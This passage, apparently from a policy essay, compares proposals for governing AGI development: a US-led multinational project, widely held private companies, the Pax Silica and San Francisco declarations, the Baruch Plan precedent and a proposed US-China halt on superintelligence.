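They expected a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could also restrain that race, and competition sometimes improves safety, since companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China was unclear. Combining Western computing power might extend the American lead, but China might respond by centralising its own development, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

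It was also unclear whether one project would be more secure. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more attractive target and could face serious attacks earlier. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to target. Hadshar and Davidson thought that having one project would do more to stop weaker thieves from stealing the model weights than to stop China.

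They identified three ways in which a single project would concentrate power, and multinational control addresses only part of the problem:

| How one project concentrates power | What multinational control would change |
|---|---|
| It removes competitors that could expose abuses or offer safer AI | Partner governments could inspect the project, but no rival developers would remain |
| It weakens the incentive to sell advanced AI widely | Members could negotiate access, but no competitor would force the project to offer it |
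| It ties the developer closely to the US government | Other governments would gain votes and some control over the hardware |

Hadshar and Davidson worry that a small group might secretly train AI to be loyal to that group, which is easier when few outside experts can examine the AI. Partner countries could supply expert inspectors if the treaty gave them enough access, but that access would create another security risk.

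Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But they ask what would stop the project from abandoning this arrangement once it had enormous power. MacAskill's answer is to give other governments some of that power from the start. That is better than relying on the project's good will, but competing developers are a more robust check because none needs the others' permission to exist.

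The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. This would spread power more widely than Intelsat for AGI, but would require far more of the world to agree to slow down.

### Widely owned private companies

Bostrom proposes keeping AGI development in private companies and opening their shares to investors worldwide. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or impose special taxes on their profits. The model allows for one company or several, and he takes no position on which is better.

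In one version, a single American company would sell several classes of shares. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with ten or a thousand votes would go to founders, other key parties or citizens of countries that accepted common safety rules. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The company could spread its data centres across several countries to make seizure harder.

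Bostrom thinks this would be quicker than creating a new international body, because company law and stock markets already exist. It also wouldn't need a large government budget, and politicians, business leaders and foreign governments who owned shares would have a financial reason to defend the company's independence.

He argues that it would also be fairer than a national project, since the United States has only 4.2% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans shared a national project equally, the coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for existing share ownership. The argument is weaker against an international project, because the same calculation would give about 0.91 if the citizens of MacAskill's nine founding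 countries, about 9% of humanity, shared one equally. MacAskill's actual design favours Americans over the other founders' citizens, but also reserves a tenth of the equity for countries in good standing.

Bostrom's plan still depends on the US government keeping its promises. He admits that AGI companies might be more tempting to nationalise than defence contractors, because they could earn huge profits while destroying jobs instead of creating them. Trump's interest in a public stake makes nationalisation a practical concern. Rival states might still build their own AGI, since owning shares in these companies would not protect them if the US restricted exports of the technology.

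Private development can concentrate power too. A commenter on MacAskill's proposal at Forethought points out that one company might pull ahead of the rest, and that chief executives, even if evenly matched, might form a closer clique than national leaders would, since they might all be American and think alike. *AGI and World Government* adds that a company's AGI might answer to the chief executive, who could outwit or ignore the board. It also predicts that the government would step in once a company became powerful enough, hastily creating a national project without allies.

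Keeping several companies in competition would reduce these dangers, provided regulators could enforce safety rules on all of them. The voluntary American accord of 2026 falls well short of that. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The case for private development over Intelsat for AGI depends heavily on whether the United States can govern AI domestically.

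MacAskill has moved towards the private option. He had already worried that an international project would be an untested form of government, make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would. He has since become more hesitant because he now thinks a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves algorithms without needing more chips, is more likely to be relatively muted. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment.

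A smaller intelligence explosion would make it less likely that one project could rule the world, and easier alignment would make a monopoly less necessary for safety. The commercial argument is harder to rely on, because customers can reward AI that behaves well in everyday work but cannot easily judge how it will behave when it does AI research with little supervision. Both possibilities weaken the case for any government project, national or international, but neither makes a national project better than an international one. If the explosion turned out to be large and the US government took over its AI companies, a check from other governments would matter as much as before.

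## Would the United States, its allies and China agree to it?

MacAskill would like a small group of democracies to agree on common demands before approaching Washington. Meanwhile, advocates inside the United States would press the government to open talks. Other countries could join once the two sides had a deal. In his Forethought note, he tentatively calls the project feasible, but he is more confident that it is worth having a design ready in case an event suddenly changes political opinion.

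### What the United States would gain

MacAskill's main selling point is that the project would entrench American dominance, because the United States would largely control a monopoly on AGI. He also lists more specific inducements:

- Other countries would share the cost.
- Foreign researchers would have less reason to fear that they were helping one country to dominate their own.
- Leading American researchers might be readier to join, and to put up with strict security rules, than if their own government ran the project alone. MacAskill thinks this would help most if the president were unpopular among them.
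- Suppliers would put the project first in the queue for advanced chips, expand their factories, and perhaps refuse to sell their best chips to anyone else.

Private investors pay for AGI development now, so sharing the cost would appeal only to a government that had already decided to pay for it. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) puts Meta's capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion. MacAskill expects a $1 trillion training run by the end of the decade. Even if later investors bought every share open to them, the United States would pay about $580 billion of that, and its eight partners about $170 billion. The American payment exceeds the country's 52% stake because countries in good standing get a tenth of the equity free. A run ten times larger would cost the United States $5.8 trillion, roughly four fifths of what the federal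 government spends in a year. An international project would cost American taxpayers less than a national one of the same size, but far more than leaving AGI to companies.

A secure supply of chips is a better reason for the United States to agree, but it has found a way to pursue that without giving other countries a vote.

### Pax Silica and its members

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF.

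Pax Silica trains no models and gives its members no control over anyone else's. The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages partnerships throughout the AI industry, including on frontier models, but it is a non-binding statement about trade and investment. Its signatories "endeavor to provide access" to the technology for trusted partners. It also reflects a different view of government's role from MacAskill's treaty, which would forbid companies to train the largest models without permission. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said in a speech in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (reported in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

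In November 2026 the United States proposed a broader text, the San Francisco Declaration, which treats the protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure as a shared responsibility. Its ten signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Even this declaration created no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观察者网.

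MacAskill's nine founders took different positions on the two declarations:

| Proposed founders | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea | Signed in December 2025 | Among the first ten signatories |
| Germany, Netherlands | Joined by June 2026 | Not among the first ten |
| Canada | Observer only | Not among the first ten |
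| New Zealand | Not a member | Not among the first ten |

Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Helberg announced the German and Dutch accessions at a summit in Washington. 观察者网, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that both countries were expected to sign the San Francisco text within days, along with Sweden and the European Commission. On 25 November, however, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* still described the text as an agreement between the United States and nine others.

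Seven of the nine proposed founders thus already work together on AI supply chains, which could make a broader agreement easier to negotiate. But Pax Silica makes MacAskill's offer less attractive to Washington. If allies will help secure American chip supplies in exchange for investment and a promise to try to provide access, the United States has little reason to give them votes in return for the same help.

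### What if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion?

MacAskill thinks the US decision depends on what its leaders expect from AI. If they expect a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, sharing the cost will matter relatively more to them. If they take seriously the possibility that algorithms will become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, or that the economy will start doubling every year, they would accept much larger costs to secure AGI, and other governments would be willing to do more extreme things to avoid being shut out.

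He thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't expect one. He suggests that people could make politicians more aware that an intelligence explosion is possible.

Expecting an intelligence explosion could easily make the United States less willing to share control. A leader who expects one has more to fear from angry allies, but also more to lose by sharing. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected one and wanted the US government to run the project. The US government's actions in 2026 also suggest that alarm about AI can make it less willing to share. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports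 that the department lifted the order on 30 June but could reimpose it. On the same day, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

The order was a response to possible misuse of two models, so it is only weak evidence of how the government would treat AGI. Still, it applied to citizens of all eight countries that MacAskill wants as America's founding partners, in the same month the United States was recruiting new members for Pax Silica. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

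### Could the allies force the United States to share?

MacAskill suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or to sell them to China instead. They could also threaten to bar their citizens from American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival, which he calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the European consortium that broke Boeing's dominance. Some could even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, although this is hard to imagine from countries that rely on the United States for their defence.

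The Netherlands has some leverage because ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, but refusing to sell new machines would mainly slow the growth of chip production. Existing factories and data centres would keep running, perhaps for long enough to finish AGI. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML depends on American components, including light sources made in San Diego. South Korea could do damage sooner, since its companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Taiwan could do the most damage, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group.

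The June order is some evidence that foreign researchers matter too. AI Frontiers argues that keeping it in place would have been like telling Anthropic to stop developing models, because foreign employees are crucial to that work. A mass departure would therefore hurt US AI development, but governments would struggle to cause one, since democracies rarely forbid their citizens to work abroad and many researchers would probably rather stay.

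Closing markets would deprive American companies of revenue, but it would also hurt the countries that did it. AI Frontiers points out that Europe needs frontier models to find weaknesses in its own software before attackers do. It recommends that Europe instead build data centres to host American companies' models, which would give it computing power it could withhold. Those companies are so short of computing power that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. High energy costs, slow planning and fragmented capital markets make it hard for Europe to build the data centres.

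An Airbus for AGI would need both money and time. Meta's capital spending for 2026 exceeds Germany's defence budget, but its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Airbus was founded in 1970 but did not deliver more airliners than Boeing in a year until 2003. MacAskill accepts that other democracies could build up their own AI only if AGI takes longer to arrive. In the meantime, they could buy chips and promise to use them only in an international project.

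He also admits that most of these threats are far outside current politics. He replies that governments would behave very differently if they knew that AGI was close and that they risked losing all their power. Since the treaty would leave the United States in control of most things, he thinks the threats might not need to be very credible.

Allies would be most willing to carry out their threats when AGI was close, but by then the United States might already have the chips it needed. Mild pressure might persuade the United States to give its partners a say over how the AI should behave. It seems much less likely to win them kill switches and half the project's data centres, the larger concessions that would protect them if the United States broke its word.

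All of this assumes that the allies act together. AI Frontiers recommends that European countries coordinate with Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, but says they have few channels for doing so. The June restrictions ended in under three weeks, too soon to test whether the allies could coordinate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the restrictions ended because Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and report malicious use.

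### Would the allies accept an American majority?

One commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's proposal doubts that other countries would want to join. The commenter writes that the United States could decide ordinary matters alone, and the Five Eyes countries could decide major ones with 67% of the votes. The commenter calls this a "permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes" that Europe, China, South America and the Middle East would all have reason to reject.

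The figure is wrong, because all nine founders together, including four outside the Five Eyes, would hold 67%. If the partners divided their stakes by the size of their economies, the Five Eyes would hold about 58%. A major decision also needs six founders, and the Five Eyes would be only five. The arrangement isn't meant to be permanent, although the United States might be able to delay its replacement.

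The objection is stronger as a complaint about the nine founders. Everyone else could hold at most 33% of the votes, and blocking a major decision would take a third of a percentage point more. India and Brazil could buy shares, as could France, a nuclear power with its own AI industry, but they could not stop anything the founders agreed on. On ordinary matters, the founders could not stop the United States either.

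MacAskill calls the restricted membership "unrepresentative and unjust" but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any real international control. He argues that the United States would not accept less influence and would otherwise probably build AGI without giving anyone else a vote. This is a good answer for the eight partners, who would go from having no say to being able to veto major decisions if any four of them agreed. It is a weaker answer for other countries, which would get some equity and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty, but would have to trust the founders to keep that promise.

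Some governments also see a third possibility, which is to depend less on American AI. After the June order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against relying too heavily on particular models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The European Union had already launched a plan that month to expand its own data centres and chip production. Other suppliers would protect these countries from losing access to today's models, but would offer little protection against a United States that had superintelligence.

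European governments were wary even of the San Francisco Declaration. According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), they complained of vague definitions, disagreed about terminology for superintelligence, and feared losing their freedom to regulate. A binding treaty would make all three disputes harder to resolve, since its rules would depend on the definitions and the United States would hold a majority of the votes on ordinary matters. The Europeans might still prefer a treaty because it would give Germany and the Netherlands votes.

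### What the treaty offers China

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding members because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. He also leaves out Taiwan, for China's sake, but it could still buy a stake as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, and might get a discount in return for providing chip factories.

If China bought shares, it would receive profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips. But even if it bought all of the 23% open to later investors, it could not block a major decision that the founders supported.

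China could instead stay outside the project in good standing, if it verifiably kept to the training limit and did not attack members. Under the treaty, such countries would get trade, some access to the project's models and "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". They would divide a tenth of the project's equity, with half of that tenth split equally between countries and half by population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, China would receive about 1% of the total equity.

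The United States could apparently lower the training limit on its own, even if the limit might not seem very restrictive at first. If it did, China would depend on foreign models for the most advanced AI, and it would already have seen how quickly Washington cut off foreigners in June.

If China refused these terms, members would stop all AI-related trade with it. As AI spread through the economy, that could include most trade. The threat is weaker than it looks, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China could retaliate by withholding the rare earths and other minerals that Pax Silica members still buy from it.

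China reacted with hostility to the much milder San Francisco Declaration. On 16 November, 观察者网 reported, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed closed, exclusive groups. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". China can also offer countries an alternative international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both this organization and Pax Silica, which suggests that some countries would try to avoid choosing a side.

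### The Baruch Plan

Another LessWrong commenter asks what MacAskill would learn from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would have owned or managed the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was already building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The commenter thinks the plan failed because the race it was supposed to prevent had already begun, and believes the race between the United States and China has begun too.

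The terms for China resemble those of the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. China would have to accept limits and inspections while its rival kept the lead, under an organisation in which it could be outvoted. The terms are worse in one respect, because the United States promised to disarm eventually under the Baruch Plan, whereas Intelsat for AGI would go on to build superintelligence. MacAskill offers China more in return, including profits and trade. But a government that thought superintelligence would decide who ruled the world would be very unlikely to give up its own programme for a 1% share of a US-led one.

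Unlike the Baruch Plan, the project could start without its rival's consent, but it would need China's consent to get a monopoly. If China kept training frontier models, the project would have to rely on staying ahead, and China would have a stronger reason to catch up, steal the weights or attack the data centres. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a UN-led project because he thinks it would be more feasible, make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and avoid deadlock in the Security Council. But he lists the greater danger of racing or conflict with China among its disadvantages.

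### An agreement that starts with China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so they would not want an international project to build it either.

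Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, and monitor those above 10^22. Because better algorithms could make small runs dangerous, it would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners used them for. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. Countries that refused to take part could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary.

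China has to join from the start because a halt fails if any capable developer continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years. The two would therefore be the first members of the governing council, and each could independently verify the other's compliance.

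This solves one of the problems with MacAskill's offer, since China would not have to stop while the United States continued. For the same reason, the United States would have to concede more. It would give up its lead in AI, let a rival check its data centres and risk revealing sensitive information. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these costs and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

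America's allies might like it less than Intelsat for AGI. They would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence, but they would have no seats on the council at first. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit other powerful countries, or those with particular leverage over AI, which could include the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines.
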